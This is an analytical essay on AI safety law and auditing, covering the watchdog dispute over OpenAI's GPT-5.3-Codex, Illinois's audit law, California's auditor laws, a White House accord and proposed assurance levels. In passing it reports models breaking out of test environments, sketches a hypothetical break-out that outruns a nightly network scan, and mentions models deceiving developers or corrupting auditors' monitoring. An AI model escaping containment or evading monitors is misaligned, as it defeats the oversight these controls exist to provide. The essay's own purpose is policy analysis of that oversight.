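### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five or six weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's own Preparedness Framework. This account relies on Nolan's 2026 Fortune report, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework sorts models by risk, and this was the first model OpenAI had placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity. For such models, the framework requires special safeguards against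 misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

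OpenAI appears to have broken its framework if the safeguards apply to every model with high cyber risk. If they apply only to models that are also autonomous, as OpenAI reads them, compliance depends on how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was. OpenAI judged this itself, using proxy tests and the opinions of internal experts, and has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

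OpenAI has the weaker position on the wording. It could have amended the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows with a short justification. Instead, it explained the framework in a document about one model, leaving readers to work out which text was binding. That does not settle whether it broke the law. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not require them to read frameworks this way.

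SB 1047 would have addressed this problem by requiring a safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. An ambiguous protocol would itself have been a violation, so the company would have had a reason to remove the ambiguity before anyone accused it. An auditor would also have had to ask which reading was correct.

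No public enforcement action appears to have followed in the next few months. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. According to Fortune (2026), Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over claims that it had hidden the risks of ChatGPT, and called this the first lawsuit by a state against the company and its chief executive. If he was right, California had not sued over GPT-5.3-Codex by then. California may be investigating confidentially, or may have quietly decided not to pursue the case.

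### Before and after January 2026

According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made binding what those companies already did, so its effect on them was bound to be limited. It should have more effect on a developer that had published nothing, or on one that is thinking of stopping.

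Since the law took effect, the wording of the frameworks has changed in ways the law's supporters would not have chosen. Anthropic removed its most demanding promise, and OpenAI interpreted a safeguard narrowly. Neither change shows that the developers now run weaker tests.

There is even less evidence about what developers do in practice. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its "full testing and governance process", but that process predates the law, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. Neither company has publicly attributed a new test, a stronger safeguard or a delayed release to SB 53. If a developer changed its methods because of the law, the evidence would probably be in its internal-use summaries or its employees' reports, which the public cannot see.

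The Codex dispute does show one practical effect of SB 53. Before 2026, a company accused of ignoring its own framework could have answered that the framework was voluntary. OpenAI instead had to argue that it had complied, and to explain publicly what its safeguard meant and how it had judged the model's autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called SB 53's floor low, since it asks for little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it, but the law still gave his group something to hold the company to.

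## Illinois's audit requirement and California's auditor laws

In 2026 Illinois adopted the yearly audit requirement that California's legislature had dropped from SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). In September California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

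The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows the California and New York laws. It uses the same thresholds and lists the same ten topics for the framework. Its whistleblower rules follow California's, and its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and $3 million penalty for repeat violations follow New York's. DLA Piper observes that Illinois generally chose the stronger version where the two states differed. For the framework itself, however, Illinois kept California's looser wording instead of New York's "in detail", which makes an audit harder because a vague promise gives an auditor very little to check.

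### When the duties begin

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law, while DLA Piper names only the audit as starting then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts both the framework and the audit in 2028. This matches the statute, whose framework duty opens with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028".

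The rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From that date developers must publish transparency reports, report incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and file a yearly statement of their ownership and contacts. For the first year, their transparency reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This will make little practical difference because California already requires the same companies to have one.

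The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if that is later. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and no period it must cover. So a developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish the report well into 2029.

### What the auditor does

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which sets the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. It does not cover the duty to report incidents in Section 15 or the whistleblower rules in Section 20, although Cooley and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe it as covering the whole Act. An auditor could therefore find no violation at a developer that had failed to report an incident to the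 state, unless the developer had also violated its own framework or made a false statement.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A general audit firm could meet this requirement by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The Act does not ban auditors from selling other services to their audit clients, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, or require developers to change auditors. A firm that helped write a developer's framework might therefore be able to audit it, unless a court treated the consulting work as a financial interest.

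The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including full versions of anything it published with redactions. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid taking notes or keeping copies. The Act does not expressly grant access to staff, computer systems or the models, so a developer could hand over the log of a safety test but refuse to let the auditor rerun the test. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes more than paper, but the developer is paying the auditor, who has no power to compel the developer to provide more.

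The report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and the reason for it
- recommendations for improving the policies and processes that ensure compliance
- "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility and the power to act on it
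- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer does not have to follow the recommendations or explain why it refuses, whereas online platforms in the EU must at least give their reasons.

### Compared with section 404(b)

The Illinois audit is an audit of compliance, the fourth of the five steps of obligation. The assessment of internal controls could raise it to the fifth, but the Act leaves open most of the questions that section 404(b) and the standards under it settle.

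| | Section 404(b) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | An outside framework, usually COSO | The developer's own framework and the duties in Section 10 |
| What counts as a control | AS 2201 defines it | No definition |
| Grading of failures | Three grades, and one material weakness makes the controls ineffective | "Substantially complied" and "material deviations", with no definition of either |
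| Who signs | The auditor, the chief executive and the chief financial officer | The lead auditor |
| Who inspects the auditors | The PCAOB | Nobody |
| What the public sees | The auditor's full opinion | A summary and a redacted report |

In Illinois, as in California, a developer can rewrite its framework, so it could weaken a promise before the audit and be audited against the new text. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which could add some outside criteria to the audit. Those criteria would bind the developer only if it committed to following them.

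The audit must also be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the US, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover planning, evidence and independence, but not how strong a safeguard against biological misuse should be. Without firmer criteria, a cautious accountant might decline to give a conclusion, and a less cautious one could do a light review and still claim to have followed the standards.

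DLA Piper notes that the Act does not define "internal controls". California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same phrase but would have had a state agency write rules for the audits, whereas the Illinois law gives nobody that task. Latham & Watkins suggests that internal controls could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight, procedures for escalating incidents, periodic internal reviews and a process for changing the framework. One auditor could check all of these by reading minutes and organisation charts. Another might also treat the barriers around a model under test as a control and try to get through them. Either report would be "a detailed assessment", and the developer chooses the auditor.

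The auditor also does not have to conclude whether the controls are effective. A report could describe at length who is responsible for what without evaluating whether the arrangement works.

Suppose a developer keeps 39 of the 40 promises in its framework, or 97.5 per cent, but breaks its promise to have outsiders test its most capable model for help with biological weapons before release. An auditor applying AS 2201 would judge that failure by how much harm it could let through, not by the share of promises kept, and it alone could decide the overall conclusion. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor could write that the developer had "substantially complied" and list the missed test further down as a material deviation. The developer could then open its summary with the finding of substantial compliance, although it would risk a penalty if the summary were misleading.

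Auditors and developers have a reason to haggle over the word "material". Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, so the Attorney General could penalise any deviation that an auditor describes. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Companies that admitted to weak accounting controls had a similar problem when their accounts later proved wrong.

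The Illinois Act does not require any executive to certify anything, so it lacks the pressure that New York's cybersecurity certificate puts on its signers. The auditor must assess whether senior staff have real authority, but those staff can wait for the auditor to find a problem.

Illinois does not license the auditors or review their work. The Act's penalties, which include up to $1 million for a first failure to have the audit done, apply only to developers. A developer could therefore look for the least demanding firm that seems competent. After two decades of inspections, the PCAOB still finds many audits with too little evidence, and auditors whom nobody inspects are unlikely to do better. If Illinois later created an inspector, the ban on copying materials could leave that inspector with few working papers to read.

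Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of redactions it made and the justification for them, as far as those concerns allow.

State officials can request access to the report, but only "with redactions", so they may see no more than the public can read on the website. The Illinois Act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from the public-records law, which suggests that lawmakers expected it to hold some, but nothing requires developers to provide them. The Attorney General could probably obtain the full report in a lawsuit, though officials would first need some reason to suspect a violation, and the evidence for one might be in the redacted text.

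The following year's auditor can partly check a report's redactions. The redaction rules are in Section 10, so that auditor can ask whether the previous year's redactions were necessary. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

### Support, opposition and the federal government

The Illinois bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the chief sponsor, described the law as a way to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", the Illinois Senate Democrats reported. At the signing, according to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were captive to interests that profit from having no regulation.

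Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The administration's approach to AI risk is mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave several federal departments a larger role in managing AI risks and set up a review of new frontier models, which Latham & Watkins describes as voluntary.

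Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported in July that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law, but thought Illinois's might be "more exposed" because of its audit requirement. A developer could also sue, perhaps using the First Amendment argument that defeated part of the conflict-minerals rule, since Illinois makes companies publish an auditor's account of their violations. But the court in that case objected to forcing companies to describe their products in a particular way, and a factual report by an independent auditor may be easier to defend.

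A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the Illinois Act's rules if the state has designated it as equivalent. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. To qualify in Illinois, the federal rule must itself require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) emphasises, and those audits must cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit omits. The state's audit requirement would therefore still apply if a federal standard were weaker, unless Congress overrode state law. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it has violated the Illinois Act.

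A shortage of auditors may be a more immediate problem. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to be qualified at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. It suggests that firms that have done cybersecurity audits could acquire the expertise by 2028.

### California's verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 was by then much narrower than its earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out. In an early one, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and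 also a reason to favour whichever body certified most readily.

By mid-2026 the bill had no such presumption but would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and another for systems that substantially exceed it. Auditors would then have had criteria written by someone other than the developer, which the Illinois audit lacks. Lawmakers removed the commission from the bill in August.

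The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a smaller job to an existing body, the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide how auditors can apply to become "independent verification organizations", what qualifies them, and when to suspend them. In setting the criteria, it must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts to help identify standards.

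Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which the agency can consider when deciding whether to designate it. The agency thus vets the applicants more than their measurements. Once designated, an organisation sends the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include its findings about any company.

SB 813 does not require a developer to engage one of these organisations or to undergo an audit in order to operate in California. A developer might still want an audit for use in court, where having had one is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its model caused harm. This would help a developer much less than the presumption in the early draft.

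### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out these audits, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). No company has to commission an audit, but any firm a developer hires to check its controls under SB 53 will need to be registered.

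Registration is not a test of competence. An applicant pays a fee, lists its certifications and the California laws it audits under, and supplies an operating procedure that names any standards it applies. The state must publish a notice that registration is no endorsement. The rules for the audit itself are more demanding:

- Auditors may not assess a system or control that they materially helped to design or run.
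- Someone who had a responsible role in the subject of the audit may not audit that company for 12 months after leaving it.
- Nobody may negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit.
- The report must describe each deficiency's remedy where appropriate, any gaps in the evidence, and matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess.
- The auditor must keep the documents supporting its results for ten years.

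Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, including those for attestation. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. The agency may investigate complaints about other auditors, and can remove a firm from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Unlike the PCAOB, the agency has no duty to inspect audits routinely, so it may never learn of a poor audit that neither side complains about. The audited company receives the report, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

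Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the two bills as complementary. The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, which covers public hearings, the Chamber's witness argued that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors and that a register without them would "breed distrust". The final law partly meets this objection by postponing registration from 2027 to 2029 and requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Chamber's argument is stronger against Illinois's law, under which developers must buy an audit a year earlier and no official is responsible for finding audit standards.

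### Would California's rules apply to an Illinois audit?

California's independence rules would fill some of the gaps in Illinois's law, but it is unclear whether they apply to Illinois audits. A developer will probably use one framework for both states, so an auditor who checks it for Illinois is also examining controls that California law requires, which could make the work a covered AI audit. However, AB 1405 exempts audits required by another statute if that statute became operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". The Illinois audit requirement starts in January 2028. The exemption would not apply if the phrase refers to when AB 1405 takes effect, which would normally be January 2027, the January after the governor signs it. If the phrase refers to the registration duty of 2029, the Illinois audit is exempt.

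The two laws could also conflict in practice. A registered auditor must keep evidence for ten years, but an Illinois developer may forbid the auditor to copy anything. The auditor could perhaps keep a description of what it read and the tests it ran, but a later investigator would have to trust that description.

Virginia has gone less far than Illinois or California. Its recent law, SB 384, directs officials to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a system of independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper.

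## The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Less than three months after Illinois enacted its audit law, the Trump administration sought outside audits of AI developers without legislation. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term the administration now uses for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

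The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is only one page long, but it resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act more closely than the California and New York laws do. Those laws require developers to produce documents, while the accord calls for controls, people to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee.

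### The four layers

The accord consists of "four layers of controls and audits", each with a counterpart in American financial reporting. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text.

| Layer | What each company should do | Counterpart under Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Internal controls over financial reporting |
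| 2. An internal team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems | Management's own assessment under section 404(a) |
| 3. An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | The auditor's attestation under section 404(b) |
| 4. An independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, receive their reports, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | The audit committee |

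The accord goes further in two ways than the laws described so far. It applies to training as well as deployment, so it includes break-outs during tests, which California's incident rules and the EU's AI Act may not cover. It also makes both the internal team and the board committee responsible for repairs, whereas section 404 sets no deadline for them.

The phrase "operating as intended" is the weak point of the accord's third layer because it covers only whether a control operates. An auditor following AS 2201 also has to consider whether the control is well designed.

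A developer might test its models in a sealed environment and scan the network log every midnight for outside connections. If a model got out at nine in the morning, it could spend fifteen hours on another company's servers before the scan raised the alarm. An auditor checking a year of records would find that the scan ran every night and raised the alarm when it should have. The control would have operated as intended, even though a nightly scan could not stop a break-out in time. A strict auditor could criticise the design under the first layer, under which models should not enter other systems, but the third layer does not require the auditor to do so.

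The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets companies choose which of the two assesses their controls. Auditors usually test what a company does, but AI evaluators usually test what a model can do, and a firm that specialises in testing models may know little about examining a company's records.

### What the accord leaves out

Most of what makes a section 404 audit demanding has no equivalent in the accord:

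- Criteria: the accord doesn't define "robust internal controls" or "alignment" or offer a way to measure them, as the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky observed in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The companies promise only to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.
- A definition of independence: nothing prevents a firm from auditing controls that it helped to design.
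- A signed statement: the six leaders signed a promise about the future. No executive has to sign a statement that the controls worked on a given date.
- A public report: the board committee receives the auditor's findings, and nobody else has to.
- A regulator: no official reads the reports or inspects the auditors. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor either.
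- A penalty: the text sets no consequence for a company that ignores it.

It also doesn't specify how often audits should take place, so a company that hired an auditor once, for one week, could claim to have carried out the third layer.

Connor Martin has worked for the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. His article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, applies the same test to the accord. He finds sensible ideas in the accord but nothing that compels anyone to act on them. The signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and he says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company broke a commitment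 worded that way. He finds the word "will" only in the promise to hold meetings.

Martin is right about that sentence, but the accord's last paragraph is firmer. It calls the controls and audits critical "regardless of whether this is required" and adds that each company is "committed to doing this". That is a public commitment, however vague, and the only way to enforce the accord depends on it.

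### Could the FTC enforce it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former policy lead at Google, explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that a company that breaks a public commitment may be deceiving the public. He knew of no other main way to enforce such commitments. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, treats the FTC's power as enough to "punish bad actors".

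The FTC's power would work best against an obvious breach, such as hiring no auditor. A company that hired one for three days' work would be much harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show what the company had promised, and the accord sets no minimum amount of audit work. The SEC's claims over SolarWinds' vague praise of its own security failed for a similar reason. The FTC would also need to learn of the breach, and the accord requires no public report that might reveal it.

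However, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may hesitate to bring a case against one of the country's leading developers because he also helps lead a federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's guide, names him as one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate that effort. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, which would put its report around 1 February 2027.

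David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argued that existing laws already punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* An audit is useful mainly because it can find faults before they cause damage.

### For and against

The signatories differed in how much they claimed for the accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident in each company's technology. Huang said that companies earn trust through safety. Amodei was more reserved and called the accord only "a start".

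He had asked for much more two weeks earlier. According to Nautilus, he argued in September that the best way to slow new model development was to regulate every frontier developer in the United States, requiring transparency, third-party audits, and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. Mehta described the accord as including an independent evaluator inside each company. But the evaluator is only "external" in the accord's text, so an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy it.

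Mehta expects companies to follow the accord mainly because they want people to use their products, and people are wary of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos survey in September found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. He also believes many people inside the companies are worried, because they see models more capable than those on sale. But an audit can win customers' trust only if they can tell a thorough audit from a token one, and the accord lets companies keep their audits private.

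Cato's analysis makes the best case for the design. It argues that outside verification can find flaws in a company's process before anyone is harmed, that letting companies choose unlicensed auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing, and that the results could later help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. The last point is somewhat persuasive, because a court could order a company to hand over the reports its board committee received. That possibility also gives a cautious company a reason to keep those reports narrow. Cato itself doubts how long voluntary rules can govern the industry, and complains that the accord doesn't explain when the government may intervene.

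Opponents mostly attacked the idea of self-regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster" in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), and Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies can define safety on their own terms. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That would go further than section 404, under which auditors report to the audit committee and the public.

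The most detailed criticism came from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems and cybersecurity and might profit from fixing the problems she identifies. Desai (2026) discloses this interest in *Schellman CEO* and points out that the accord does not establish who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessment firm might accept a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it, and leave customers thinking that the whole system had passed.

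She recommends minimum qualifications, defined criteria, disclosure of commercial relationships, reports that state their limits clearly, and independent review of the assessors' work. She also recommends accreditation "where appropriate", which would favour firms that already have it, such as hers. But the gaps she describes are plain from the accord's text, and financial auditors have had to accept most of her remedies for two decades. She also wants the requirements to suit smaller developers, who could not afford an assessment designed for Google.

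Desai doubts that any one profession can do the work. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance firms know how to examine governance and evidence. She cites a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The service would not by itself give an auditor criteria for deciding whether a developer may safely train its next model.

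### What the signatories have done since

For two months the accord had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
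- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

None of the six appears to have publicly named an auditor by the time of the meeting, and neither the accord nor the December list requires them to. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the second layer may need little new work, and a company could meet that deadline by giving an existing team a new title.

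The dates are still an improvement because an outsider can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and the FTC would have a much clearer promise to enforce.

The order of the deadlines is odd, however, because the companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor will have to agree on the scope and price of the work without knowing what it will measure the controls against. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, when they can hardly have a completed audit to read, so their first review will probably rest on what managers tell them. Under Section 404, by contrast, auditors already had a standard and the COSO framework when companies started complying.

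The new standards will also be "internal". If each company writes its own, the auditor will be checking the company against its own document, as in Illinois. Common standards from the regular meetings would be better, although the six companies would still be writing the rules for their own audits. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A shared standard for testing network controls would probably be easy to defend, but a shared rule on when to delay a release would look more like competitors agreeing to restrict supply.

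### Four federal proposals

Congress could supply the criteria, the regulator and the penalties that the accord lacks. Crowell & Moring sees many of the accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, including internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. This bill and three other proposals differ in who performs the main check.

| Proposal | Distinctive check | Form |
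|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed verification bodies | A bill in the House of Representatives |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verification bodies | A draft |
| Anthropic's proposal | Registered evaluators | A draft bill written by a developer |
| National AI Charter, from Representative Pramila Jayapal | Quarterly certifications, signed under penalty of perjury | A framework for legislation |

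A licence, registration and a signature protect in different ways. Suppose a developer's alarm for break-outs stops working for three weeks, and an engineer repairs it without telling anyone senior.

A licensed body that reviewed the alarm's records would probably find the gap. If it missed the gap through carelessness, it could lose its licence, but only if someone checks the licensed bodies. The PCAOB's experience suggests that this supervision matters at least as much as the licence.

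Registration may mean much less, as with California's register of AI auditors, though a federal register could be stricter. But a registered evaluator that tests only the models might show that a model can break out and never learn that the alarm was off.

Before signing a quarterly certification in early October, an executive would want each team to confirm that its safeguards had worked since July, and an engineer who knew of a gap would have to report it or lie. A yearly certification could miss a great deal because models change within months. The threat of perjury adds less than it seems to. Perjury requires stating something the signer does not believe, either under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury, so an executive who asked no questions and heard of no problem would be hard to convict. New York's regulator, by contrast, has penalised companies for incorrect cybersecurity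 certifications without a criminal trial.

Certification and audit work best together, as in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because each can bring out faults that the other would miss.

All four proposals face an obstacle in Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who has called for voluntary commitments and has great influence over which bills come to a vote. The accord itself suggests only that laws may make sense "over time". The FRONTIER Act was before Congress in late October. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again to revive it. A member of Congress must introduce the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's text as bills before they can become law, and Jayapal's framework would first have to become a bill.

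### What happens to the state audits

The accord has no effect on state law, so signing it does not exempt a company from Illinois's audit. It is also unlikely to count as an equivalent federal rule under the Illinois Act, since it doesn't mention reporting incidents to the government.

State law may instead strengthen the accord. If a signatory's auditor examines controls that California law also requires, the work may fall under AB 1405, the state's law on AI auditors. That law's independence rules would then supply part of the definition that Desai found missing. A company could also use one firm for its audits under the accord and Illinois law. Because Illinois requires a published summary, some findings that the accord leaves private would become public.

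A federal statute could change all this, depending on what Congress writes about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. If the statute sets a minimum standard, Illinois can keep its audit requirement and add to it. If it doesn't address pre-emption, state rules generally survive unless they conflict with federal ones, and companies and states may litigate for years over what counts as a conflict. If it expressly overrides state rules on frontier AI, the Illinois audit requirement ends, even if no federal audit replaces it.

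The timing of an override matters as much as its content. Suppose Congress passed a law in mid-2027 that ended state audit duties at once and gave an agency two years to license verification bodies. The Illinois duty that starts in January 2028 would never take effect. The federal audit might be better, but no developer would face a compulsory audit until at least mid-2029. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state audits in force until the first federal ones begin.

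## An audit of AI safety controls: the proposed assurance levels and a worked example

The White House accord calls for each company to hire an outside auditor or evaluator but does not specify how much work that person must do. Brundage and colleagues had proposed a way to specify this eight months earlier, in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would show readers how much an auditor had examined and how much the auditor had taken on trust. Some of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the plan.

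### Four levels of assurance

The assurance levels measure how confident the auditor is in its findings, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, with and without safety filters; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
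| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff from several departments | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including model weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Elaborate deception that also corrupts the auditor's monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
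| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and the authors concede that some other professions would not call this an audit. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but still assumes that the company is not trying to deceive anyone. An AAL-2 auditor might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules.

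Only AAL-1 was feasible when the proposal appeared. Under the proposal's timeline, AAL-2 could follow by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. The possible dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were early 2027 and late 2027, both uncertain and dependent on large investments. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China.

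They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, which is at least as much as California's maximum penalty for breaking a promise in a framework. A company would therefore not pay for the audit just to avoid the fine.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

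An auditor can be right about a model and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the main product while staff use a riskier internal version.
- Engineers loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit.
- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the parts are unsafe together.
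- The company protects its public service well and stores its model weights badly.

The models that reached outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, so an audit of released products alone would not have covered those incidents. This is a good argument for including internal use, security and decision-making in audits, as the proposal does.

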